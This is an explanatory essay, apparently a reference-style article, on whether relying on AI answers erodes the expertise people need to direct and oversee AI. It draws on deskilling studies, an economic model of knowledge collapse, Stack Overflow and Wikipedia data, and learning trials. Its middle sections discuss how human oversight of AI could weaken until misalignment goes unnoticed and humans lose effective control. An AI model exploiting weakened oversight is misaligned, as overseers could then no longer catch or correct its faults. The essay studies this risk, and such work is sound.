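# Do easy AI answers erode the expertise needed to direct and oversee AI?

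## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

People who oversee an AI system need to know something about the work it does. An engineer who reviews AI-written code has to be able to read code, and a physician who can overrule a diagnostic program has to know the disease. Most of them learned by doing the work themselves, and AI now does a growing share of that work. The worry is that if people can always get a usable answer by asking AI, they may stop learning the facts and reasoning behind it. In time, too few people may be able to direct AI systems, judge their output and correct their mistakes. Researchers discuss this worry under several names, including deskilling, enfeeblement and the oversight paradox.

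Suppose a programmer has to write code with a software library (a package of ready-made functions) that she has never used. She asks an AI assistant, pastes in its correct answer, and the program runs. A month later she needs something similar and asks again. This time the answer contains a fault that shows only when two tasks finish in an unusual order. It looks much like the first answer, and she can't tell which one is faulty.

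One experiment has come close to testing the first half of that story. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers work with a library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then tested both groups on it. According to a summary from the AI company Anthropic, the developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which require recognizing that code is wrong and understanding why. The AI group was only slightly faster, taking about 23 minutes rather than 25. A task this short shows how a first encounter with a tool can go, but not whether the same people would have caught up after a month of ordinary work.

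From one programmer's blind spot to a failure of human control over AI is a long way, and the argument that covers the distance has five links:

1. Cheap answers reduce learning. People who can get a result without studying will study and practise less.
2. Less learning means fewer experts. Expertise is knowledge and judgement that people build through long practice with feedback, much of it hard to write down, so a shortage of learners now becomes a shortage of experts in ten or twenty years.
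3. Oversight needs experts. People without that knowledge cannot set good objectives for AI systems, judge their output or correct them.
4. AI checking cannot fully replace the experts. Some errors get past automated checks, and only someone who knows the field will find them.
5. The loss is hard to reverse. Once the experts have retired, nobody is there to train successors, and perhaps nobody notices the need.

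Any of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true. People might use AI as a tutor, in which case they would still learn while getting easy answers. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a school experiment in which pupils who practised with a tutoring version of an AI tool later did no worse without it than pupils who had never had one. Most people might learn less while future experts learn as much as before. Oversight might need less knowledge than it seems to wherever results are easy to test, since people can check a result without understanding how it was produced. A second AI system might catch what people miss. And a society that let a skill lapse might relearn it from books and from the few people who kept it up.

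The consequences also depend on which assumption fails. If easy answers do not reduce learning, the argument fails, though experts could still run short for other reasons, such as firms hiring fewer juniors. If AI is good enough at checking, the loss of expertise may sadden those who lose it without threatening oversight. If the loss is easy to reverse, the harm is limited to some expense and some bad years.

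The whole chain is also less likely than any one of its links. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier links hold, should give the whole chain about one chance in three. But no link has to hold everywhere. A shortage of competent people in a single field, such as power grid control, could do great harm even if expertise elsewhere remained strong. The evidence is also uneven. Researchers have measured learning and skill loss in particular groups over hours or months, while the idea that a whole society could stop learning comes from an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues.

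### Shallow answers, lost skills and oversight

A shallow answer gives its user a result, which may be correct, but not the understanding needed to check, adapt or extend it. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey and interview study, describes one participant who had used AI to build a project in an unfamiliar set of technologies. The developer could verify what the program did but not the code underneath. The same code would not have been shallow for a colleague who knew those technologies, because shallowness depends on the reader as much as on the text.

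This is why a shallow answer differs from a wrong one. A wrong answer is a fault in the AI system, and a better system will give fewer of them. But a better system does not by itself improve the user's understanding, and it may well make matters worse, because users have less reason to examine the basis for an answer when the assistant fails one time in a thousand than when it fails one time in five. There is nothing wrong with relying on shallow answers, as everyone does with medicines and bridges. It becomes a problem when the person relying on the answer is also supposed to check it.

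AI's effect on expertise depends largely on how people use it. A student with a mathematics problem can hand in the AI's solution unread, read it first, ask for an explanation with it, or ask only for a hint about where to begin, and Cash and colleagues expect each of these to affect the student differently. AI is a substitute when it replaces a person's own practice and a complement when it supports practice the person still does. Cash and colleagues also distinguish skills, which people acquire and keep through practice, from basic abilities such as working memory and attention. Studies of cognitive training have generally found that people get better at the task they train on but not at thinking in general. Because basic abilities are so hard to improve, Cash and colleagues infer that they may also be hard to erode, though the training studies did not test this. On this view, people are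 likely to lose the particular skills they hand over to AI, and less likely to become worse at thinking in general. Cash and colleagues leave open what years of use, or use from early childhood, might do.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It may have happened to the endoscopists whose rate of finding precancerous growths in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced an AI detector. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces both terms to Berzin and Topol, who introduced them with a third, mis-skilling, which means picking up faulty reasoning habits by accepting faulty AI output. All three are usually measured by unaided performance, which is how well someone does the task without AI. Deskilling is easier to detect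 than never-skilling because a surgeon's or pilot's performance can be compared with their own earlier record. A person who never had the skill has no such record, so the deficit can be found only by comparing them with someone who learned without AI, as long as such people exist.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to miss what it fails to flag. It differs from a loss of expertise because it can affect people whose skills are intact. A radiologist may be able to recognise a tumour but not look for it because the software marked nothing. More training in radiology may not fix this.

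Oversight consists of three tasks: specifying what an AI system should do, judging its output, and correcting it when it goes wrong. If a city uses AI to schedule repairs to its water mains, for example, a target that counts only the number of pipes repaired will favour the short and easy ones. Correcting the system means finding the cause of a bad schedule as well as rejecting it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight more narrowly, as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. This definition leaves out setting objectives, where a mistake may do the most damage because every later check will measure the system against the wrong target. The European Union's AI Act requires overseers to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, resist automation bias, and be ready to override or reverse what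 the system does.

Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a given kind of error without help from the usual automated check. The same person's ability can vary with the kind of error. The water engineer may spot an absurd schedule at a glance but have no idea that a pressure sensor has been reading low for a year.

### Where the worry comes from

The idea is much older than chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants in which computers had taken over the controls. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has been watching for months may handle the controls like a beginner when the process is already behaving abnormally and requires better than average skill. Knowledge also depends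 on use. People readily recall what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom instruction without practice does not give them that understanding.

This led Bainbridge to a concern about the next generation of operators. The monitors of her day had once run their plants by hand, and the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect the next generation to have. She had no measurements of a second generation, but hers is the earliest clear statement of the argument's second link. It also explains why a loss of expertise might stay hidden for years, because oversight keeps working as long as the people who learned to do the work without automation are still in their jobs.

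Another of Bainbridge's ironies suggests that expertise may be necessary for oversight but not sufficient. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, no person can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why that judgement should be trusted if human judgement was too poor for the job in the first place.

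The same fear appears on a larger scale in writing on AI safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells an openly speculative story in which overseers begin by checking AI output carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, companies drop the checks to be more efficient. Competition is the main cause, because a firm that keeps its checkers has to pay them and its rivals do not. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the story to a world in which AI does nearly all intellectual labour, people have few reasons to gain knowledge or skills, and humanity is "no longer in effective control". In that version, skills decay late, as a result of people having handed over almost everything to AI.

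Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and individuals will stop investing in human abilities as soon as they expect AI to take over a task, before it actually can. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who believes that AI will soon do translation has little reason to spend five years learning Japanese, whatever today's systems can do. Their larger argument, however, would apply even if people kept their expertise. They hold that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought, and that people will lose influence as this need disappears.

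By 2026, writers were describing the problem as a present one. *The oversight paradox*, an essay published by the World Economic Forum that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, argues that the competence to oversee AI depends on practising work that AI now does, so better AI can weaken oversight. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, where human experts score about 65%, the best AI score rose from 39% in late 2023 to roughly 94% in 2026. Those scores show AI overtaking experts, but they don't show experts getting worse. For that claim the essay relies mostly on illustrations, such as a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and writes none. Its strongest evidence is about automation bias. In flight-simulator studies, professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation misled them, even though the information they needed was in front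 of them.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. They say "oversight degrades the overseer" because an agent's user has to approve actions faster than anyone can review them, grows tired of approving, and loses touch with the work.

### How lost expertise could contribute to a catastrophe

Lost expertise would do its worst damage by letting other faults go unnoticed. For example, an AI system might be given a slightly wrong objective, or make an error that its automated checks don't cover. Someone in the office twenty years earlier would have found the results odd, but they look normal to the current staff, who lack the experience to notice. Other systems then build on the faulty output, and the organisation gives the AI system more to do because nothing seems to have gone wrong. When the harm becomes obvious, finding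 its cause requires the expertise that the organisation has lost.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) connects the worry to the largest risks. If people and institutions become worse at making decisions, they may mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations, and they become more likely to overlook misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what people want. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem may feed itself, because developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, and an overseer who approves a faulty output may also be teaching the next version that the fault is acceptable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes enfeeblement as the sum of many small decisions to delegate, each rational for the person who makes it, which together may leave people unable to recognise when an AI's advice is inappropriate.

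This argument is about what could happen, and it assumes two things besides the loss of skill. AI systems must still have serious faults, and those faults must be hard to notice without expertise, unlike a bridge collapse. It also matters who loses the skill. There is little danger in the public forgetting long division if the few thousand people who supervise critical systems keep their skills.

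### How little AI safety research studies it

The fear is common among people who work with AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Scientific American, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. AI safety researchers have recognised the problem but done little work on it. *The AI risk repository* (2024) lists people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" under the loss of human agency and autonomy. In *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the proceedings of the leading AI conferences and found that about 10 of some 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health, against more than 2,000 on AI safety as a whole. They found two papers on addiction to AI and none on deskilling. The technical documents that seven large developers published with their models between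 2022 and 2025 also gave the subject little attention.

The count is rough. Chalkidis and Søgaard matched keywords in titles and abstracts and could not check thousands of results by hand, so they would have missed a paper on whether people can supervise an AI system if the paper never used a word like "deskill". Much of the relevant research also appears elsewhere, in medicine, psychology and education journals. But even if the true count were ten times higher, the subject would still be a very small part of the field.

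They suggest several reasons, which they present as their own impressions: regulation does not require the work, companies have no commercial interest in users who rely on them less, and academics tend to follow industry's lead. The most interesting reason is that this harm is hard to test for. Testers can find hate speech or bomb-making instructions in a single output, but harm to a user's skills builds up over many conversations and isn't visible in any one of them. A shallow answer that happens to be correct will also pass a safety test.

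## Why would cheap answers reduce the incentive to learn?

Learning takes time and attention, so people usually do it for a reason. A developer might read a new library's documentation because she needs her program to run by the evening. If an assistant can give her working code in a minute, reading the documentation still takes an afternoon but no longer helps her finish sooner. The only remaining benefit is a better understanding, which would help her do things like repair the code later or tell a good answer from a bad one. She may not need to do either for months, and she will value both abilities less if she expects to have the assistant then too.

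When answers become easy to get, a person may reasonably choose to learn less. How much less depends on what else they gain from learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) combines an experiment on undergraduates with a model of how students decide whether to delegate an essay to AI. In the model, students who place less value on learning are more likely to delegate. That value includes grades, the later rewards of skill, and interest in the subject. A student who sees a degree mainly as a signal to employers has more reason to delegate than one who expects to use what it teaches.

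One decision to delegate can also make the next more likely. Older economic models of learning by doing assumed that whoever produced the work also gained the skill. *Course design in the age of AI* (2026) instead lets students choose "doing-without-learning". In its model, effort builds skill and skill makes later effort more productive, so a student who skips the early exercises gains less from working on the later ones and has a reason to skip those too. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a related result about groups. Once AI assistance passes a certain level, differences in how well people use AI make their skills diverge, and the productivity gains from further assistance can disappear as skills change.

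Companies train assistants in ways that do little to correct this. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers rely heavily on short-term signals, such as users' ratings of a conversation. Those ratings are weak evidence of whether the conversation left the user more capable. Someone with a deadline will probably rate a finished answer above a good hint.

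### The part of learning that benefits other people

Other people also benefit from what a learner works out. Suppose a software engineer tracks down a rare fault to get her system working again. If she posts an explanation on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, thousands of others may use it, and she gets almost nothing for it. Economists call such an unpaid effect on others an externality. Because of it, people learn and share less than would be best for everyone, even without AI. If an AI system repairs the fault for her, she loses her private reason to investigate, and others lose the explanation she would have written.

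In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer argues that markets make the imbalance worse. Finance, marketing and advisory firms can sell predictions about a particular customer or situation, but checking claims, repeating other people's work and reasoning in public are much harder to sell. Employers deciding whether to train beginners face a similar problem.

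Anthropologists call an older version of this problem Rogers' paradox. Copying other people takes less effort than finding things out, but if everyone copies, nobody notices when the world changes. In the original model, copying spreads until copiers do no better than those who learn for themselves, and the population ends up no better off than before anyone could copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a version with AI in which the paradox holds unless people can relearn something for themselves after copying fails. To do that, they have to notice the failure, and a user who has only shallow answers may not.

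### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which this externality can destroy a society's shared knowledge. The model separates general knowledge, which is the same for everyone (such as how a disease works), from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case (such as a particular patient's symptoms). The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more to a person who has the other. The model assumes an extreme form of this, in which context-specific knowledge is worth nothing alone. For example, a doctor who has recorded every symptom cannot treat a disease without any idea of what causes it.

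Each person in the model has to estimate two numbers, one describing the world in general and one describing her own case. An estimate succeeds if it is within one unit of the true value. Its precision is the inverse of its variance, so a precision of zero means complete ignorance. P(x) is the chance that an estimate of precision x succeeds. It rises with x, but by less and less.

The precision of general knowledge is X. This is the shared stock, and everyone can use it free of charge. The precision of a person's knowledge about her own case is

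Y = σ⁻² + λe + τ

where σ⁻² is what she knows at the start, e is her learning effort, λ is how much a unit of effort teaches her, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. Her expected payoff is

U = a·P(X) + b·P(X)·P(Y) − e^α/α

The first term is the value of general knowledge alone, and the second is the extra value of getting both estimates right, where a and b sum to 1. The last term is the burden of effort. Because α is greater than 1, each additional hour of study is more burdensome than the one before.

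She does best to study until a little more effort would cost exactly as much as it brings in:

b·λ·P(X)·p(Y) = e^(α−1)

p(Y) is the slope of P, or how much a little more precision about her own case improves her chances. Better AI advice raises τ and therefore Y. The slope is flatter at higher Y, so further study helps her less and she does less of it. A larger stock of general knowledge, X, leads her to study more, because knowing more about her own case helps her more often when the general knowledge behind it is sound. AI advice therefore substitutes for effort, while general knowledge complements it. Her contribution to the shared stock does not appear in the equation because it is too small to make any difference to her. Everyone else ignores their own contribution for the same reason.

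Suppose α is 1.5, σ⁻² is 0.5, and X, λ and b are all 1. Without AI, the equation balances at an effort of about 0.073. With AI advice of precision 2, it balances at about 0.0024, a thirtieth as much. The person is still better off, because her chance of judging her own case correctly rises from about 55% to 89%. Without AI, if X falls from 1 to 0.25, her effort falls from about 0.073 to about 0.026. These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of how real people behave.

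The stock then passes to the next cohort of learners:

X(next) = 1 / [1/(X + λ_G·I·e) + Σ²]

This cohort's learning adds λ_G·I·e, where I is the size of the community that pools its knowledge, e is effort, and λ_G is how much each unit of effort contributes. The term Σ² measures how much the world changes between cohorts. New diseases appear and programmers replace old software libraries, so if a society stopped learning, its general knowledge would become less and less useful, even if none of it were lost.

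Setting these remaining parameters to 1 shows how a gain for one cohort can become a loss for later ones. AI raises the chance of getting both estimates right from about 38% to 61% for the cohort that inherits a stock of 1. But over many cohorts the stock falls, settling at about 0.10 without AI and 0.003 with it. The chance of getting both estimates right then settles at about 13% without AI and 4% with it.

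### Gradual decline or collapse

Whether the stock shrinks or disappears depends mostly on how sharply people cut their effort when learning has less benefit. This sensitivity is called the elasticity of effort, and in this model it equals 1/(α−1). At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the benefit of a little extra effort reduces effort by about 34%.

When the elasticity is below 4, the stock shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero, and it settles at the same level from any positive starting point. The remaining stock may still be very small. In the example above, which has an elasticity of 2, the stock fell by about 97%.

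Knowledge can collapse when the elasticity is above 4. If a small stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter. With an elasticity of exactly 4, the effort people choose to make also falls to about a quarter. With a higher elasticity, it falls by more, so the stock shrinks again and the incentive to learn weakens further. A large enough stock can still sustain itself, and the level that separates recovery from collapse is the tipping point. More precise AI raises the tipping point and lowers the level at which a self-sustaining stock settles. At some precision the two levels meet, and beyond it the stock falls to zero wherever it started.

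Changing α to 1.2 gives an elasticity of 5. With the other settings as before, the stock would collapse even without AI, so I assume the community that pools its knowledge is a thousand times larger. Without AI, any stock above about 0.04 then moves towards about 0.6. With AI advice of precision 0.1, every stock declines towards zero.

If people withdraw the AI while the stock of general knowledge is still above 0.04, the stock recovers. Below that level, it keeps falling even without the AI, because so little general knowledge remains that hardly anyone finds it worthwhile to learn. Weakening the AI later may therefore not restore what was lost.

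The threshold of 4 comes from the mathematical forms that Acemoglu and colleagues chose, so nobody should expect to find it in real data. In one extension, people's contributions to general knowledge fall less steeply than their effort. If contributions fall only with the square root of effort, the threshold rises to 8.

### How accurate should AI advice be?

In the model, better AI advice first makes people better off and then worse off. At first, it greatly improves their decisions and reduces general knowledge only slightly. Once the advice is already good, further improvements barely help decisions, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it remains. The level of precision that is best in the long run is therefore below the highest that engineers could achieve. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that headlines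 claiming better AI is always worse for society were wrong.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that regulators might deliberately make AI advice less precise by adding random noise to it. They propose starting with a temporary moratorium on personalised advice, which would force people to learn for themselves and rebuild the stock of general knowledge. A permanent cap would then hold the advice's precision at the optimal level. A society that still had plenty of general knowledge could skip the moratorium. The MIT Stone Center, which issued the paper, describes the cap in a plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), as a way to reach a "sweet spot" of accuracy.

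The proposal has problems even under the model's own assumptions. The moratorium works only if the stock is still above the tipping point that applies without AI. The model also defines a policy's value as its average result over an unlimited future, so the harm to patients who get worse advice during the moratorium counts for nothing. And in very large communities prone to collapse, the best precision is at least 80% of the precision that causes collapse, so a regulator would have to set precision close to that threshold without having measured where it is.

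Kallel and El Louadi add a political objection. No company wants to make its own product worse, and a country that did so alone would fall behind others. International rules would be hard to write, because accuracy has many dimensions, and compliance would be even harder to verify. They think limits are more realistic within particular professions, some of which already have rules on the form advice may take.

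The other proposal is to pool human knowledge better, through public forums, open repositories and professional networks. In the model, this always helps because it makes each person's learning useful to more people, encourages further learning and lowers the tipping point. But the benefits diminish. In large communities, a pool ten times larger raises the precision society can tolerate by only a fixed amount. Fetzer and Kallel and El Louadi also favour public institutions that check and share knowledge, which many countries could build without waiting for a treaty.

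### What the model assumes

The model describes a collapse of shared knowledge, and nobody in it has expertise in the ordinary sense. Everyone can use all the shared knowledge without studying, as if owning a medical library were enough to know medicine. Each person also lives for only one period, so nobody's effort makes them better later. The fall in effort is more relevant to who could oversee AI, and it happens at any elasticity and doesn't require a tipping point. But people who live for one period also have no careers or reputations to think about, and these are among the main reasons real people study beyond the task in front of them.

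The base model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are open to every biologist. They also note that AI can help people share what they find. A developer who would never have written up a fix may do so if an assistant drafts the text, so society may gain more general knowledge from less effort.

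Acemoglu and colleagues examined two extensions of their model. In the first, AI improves the pooling of knowledge as well as giving advice. The stock of general knowledge still dwindles to nothing as the advice becomes extremely precise, unless pooling improves very fast. In the second, AI produces a steady supply of new general knowledge, which they call synthetic data. The stock then never falls to zero, though more precise advice still reduces it. This result assumes that the supply of new knowledge stays fixed while the advice improves. In practice the same technical progress is likely to increase both, and the extension does not establish which effect would be larger.

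Mathematics is the clearest exception to the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite an AI search that found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and AI systems that write proofs a computer can check step by step.

This weakens the wider argument less than it might seem to, because Acemoglu and colleagues make an exception for fields where a machine can check results, as in these cases and in games. They defend the assumption for fields where checking is slow or expensive, as when doctors must follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment works.

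A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, and so that the theorem is true, without anyone understanding why. Other mathematicians can build on the theorem at once, but a long proof written for a computer to check may teach them little about the ideas behind it. Someone has to turn such a proof into something people can learn from. If AI does that too, the stock of knowledge may grow while human effort keeps falling, which cannot happen in the base model.

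In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same age. Human societies include older people who have built up judgement over decades and put much of their effort into passing it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help in raising children is, according to some anthropologists, the reason humans live so long. These people don't teach in order to solve today's case, so AI that solves it doesn't remove their reason to teach. If the model included even a few of them, they would keep adding to the stock of knowledge after beginners stopped trying, and it could no longer settle at zero. Robbins likens degrading AI advice to "garbling the food supply to force children to forage".

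Robbins's mathematical point is right, and it matches the synthetic-data extension, where any independent source of knowledge also rules out a stock of zero. But the stock could still settle at a very low level. If beginners now learn less, fewer people will be able to fill the grandmothers' role in thirty years, which is Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of plant operators. Robbins's objection makes a quick collapse much less plausible and a slow one only somewhat less so.

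The two regimes depend on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. It probably varies widely between fields. Doctors and lawyers must pass exams and can lose their licences, so they cannot easily stop studying just because an assistant gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about medical training, which sets a minimum that students must learn. Hobby programmers have no such minimum.

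Kallel and El Louadi propose to measure the response by comparing teams or firms that get AI assistants at different times and recording how much each contributes to shared repositories and documentation. Even a good study of this kind would show only how visible contributions respond to the arrival of AI, whereas the threshold of 4 concerns how learning effort responds to its reward. It would also cover only the first few years, while the model is about the long run. Kallel and El Louadi also list findings that would count against the model, such as people using the time they save to solve harder problems and then sharing the solutions.

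Another suggested test is whether AI advice itself gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. That would be worth knowing, although in the base model the advice stays as precise as ever and becomes useless because people no longer have the general knowledge to apply it.

### Evidence from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Researchers can observe how much people add to public stores of knowledge, which is one of the things the model describes. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. To isolate the effect of ChatGPT, they compared the site with a Russian and a Chinese counterpart, whose users could not easily access ChatGPT, and with two mathematics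 forums, whose questions ChatGPT answered badly at the time. Relative to these sites, activity on Stack Overflow was down by about 25% after six months and by 15% on average over the period. Del Rio-Chanona et al. consider 25% a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites were also using ChatGPT.

Posting had been declining for years before that, from around 110,000 posts a week in 2016, so ChatGPT was not the only cause. But posting fell as much in those six months as it would have in more than five years on the earlier trend.

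The decline has continued. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 30 programming languages for three years after ChatGPT's release. By the end, the number of questions was about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend. They had no comparison sites, so their figure includes the effects of anything else that changed in those years.

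To see which questions had disappeared, Han and colleagues also had an AI model sort a sample of questions about Python, the site's most common language, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions on well-documented subjects, where AI has had the most text to learn from, disappeared fastest.

Advanced questions now make up a larger share of the total, but there may still be fewer of them. If the 80% fall applies to Python as well, then for every 100 questions expected under the old trend, the number of advanced questions has fallen from about 15 to about 11, and the number of basic questions from about 33 to between one and two. On this rough calculation, people are posting fewer of both, but advanced questions have fallen far less.

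Researchers disagree about who stopped posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by similar amounts among beginners and experts, and that user ratings of posts did not change significantly. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites other work that found the decline was concentrated among newer users and the remaining questions became more complex. The findings may differ partly because the first study's data ended in mid-2023, when ChatGPT could handle fewer problems. User ratings also don't measure difficulty, since a simple question can be popular.

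Which account is right matters for the supply of future experts. Han and colleagues suspect that if beginners have left, they may be losing the easy problems through which newcomers have traditionally entered the field. But a drop in posted questions does not prove that anyone learned less. A person who would have posted a question may have thought just as hard in a private conversation with an AI assistant, as Kallel and El Louadi note, or may have found an old answer that was good enough. The loss to the shared stock of answers is clearer, because other people cannot read a private conversation, though it may help the company that owns the assistant train its next model.

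The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) had the model behind ChatGPT write encyclopedia articles on subjects Wikipedia already covered. Among about 2,200 popular and recently created Wikipedia articles, they compared those that closely resembled the AI's version with those that did not. After ChatGPT's release, the similar articles got about 29,000 fewer views a month in their first six months, relative to the others. They also got about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference was not statistically significant.

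Most of this gap opened because activity on the dissimilar articles rose, while activity on the similar ones changed little. ChatGPT may have kept activity from rising on the articles it could imitate, or something else may have drawn readers and editors to the others. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, who developed the collapse model with a third co-author, also worked on this study. Their later paper cites it as evidence that both reading and writing fell, but the study did not establish a fall in writing.

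The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024, according to a statement quoted by FlowingData (2025). The foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and social media, and particularly to search engines that answer questions directly. An article in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, cites an outside estimate that monthly visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. Its author doubts that AI is the main reason and thinks younger people have moved from reading articles to scrolling through short fragments. The foundation warned in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits may eventually mean fewer volunteers. But most visitors have never edited a page, so a fall in readers could take years to affect the articles.

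## Do people who are given answers learn less?

Since 2024, researchers have reported more than a dozen trials that test whether AI makes people learn less, which the decline of Stack Overflow cannot show. They give AI to some learners and withhold it from others, then test both groups. The learners with AI scored lower in some trials and higher in others.

### Why the test has to be unaided

Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor and their homework marks rise by half. The pupils may have learned a great deal, or the tutor may have done the homework. We can't tell which from the marks, because they measure what the pupils and the tutor can do together.

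Psychologists call what the marks record performance, which is how well someone does while practising. Learning is a lasting change that still shows after a delay and in new conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the distinction into symbols. Y is the immediate output, such as an essay written with AI. K₀ is what the person could do without AI at the start, and K₁ is what she can do without it after a period of use. What she has learned is

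ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Y does not appear in this equation, so we cannot determine ΔK from any amount of data about Y. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these are data about Y, and the companies rarely know what users could do on their own afterwards.

Performance and learning can even move in opposite directions. People often remember more from practice that feels harder, because they have to recall a method instead of looking it up, or find their own mistakes. Psychologists call these desirable difficulties. An assistant that removes them makes the work faster and better, but people may learn less from it.

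In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three rounds and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. But people also scored higher with AI than they later did without it.

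An employer could easily make the same mistake. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied 573 consultants doing data science tasks outside their own skills, and gave some of them access to ChatGPT, with training. Those consultants did better on all three tasks than colleagues without it. But in a test afterwards without ChatGPT, they were not detectably better at answering technical questions. An employer who saw only the finished tasks could have concluded that they had learned some data science.

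Supervised and unsupervised tests can now give opposite results. Fan describes an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve. They scored higher on unsupervised work but lower on supervised tests of retention. A school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have seen an improvement. Students' habits may have changed for other reasons in those years.

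Even when AI is nearly always available, unaided performance matters for oversight, because an overseer has to notice when the AI is wrong, and someone who depends on the AI for the answer has nothing to compare it with. It matters little in many other jobs, where the employer cares only about the result. An ordinary exam measures the ability to notice AI errors only indirectly. A more direct test would give people faulty work and see whether they find the fault, and two of the trials below included something like this.

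### Trials in which AI users learned less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The trial took up four ninety-minute sessions, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. Some pupils practised without AI. Others used "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

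| Practice condition | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Later exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with GPT Base tended to use it as a "crutch", as Bastani and colleagues put it, and did worse once it was taken away. The hint-giving tutor, which accounts of the trial often present as the solution, prevented most of this harm. Its users more than doubled their practice grades but, as KQED reported, did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone. The pupils without AI had the lowest practice grades of the three groups, even though neither AI group beat them in the exam.

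Pupils who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that this was true even of high achievers. A pupil who wrongly believes she understands a topic has no reason to go back and study it.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss in an experiment with adults using an unfamiliar programming library. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had all programmed in Python at least weekly for more than a year. They spent up to 35 minutes on the main task and then took a quiz without AI. The AI users scored 17 points lower than the other group, a gap often reported as "17%" but equal to about a quarter of the other group's score.

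Shen and Tamkin suspect that the engineers without AI did better at debugging, the part of the quiz closest to oversight, because they had made more errors during the task and had to fix them by themselves. Those errors involved the ideas that the quiz later tested. The engineers who used the assistant made fewer of them, so they got less practice at finding faults.

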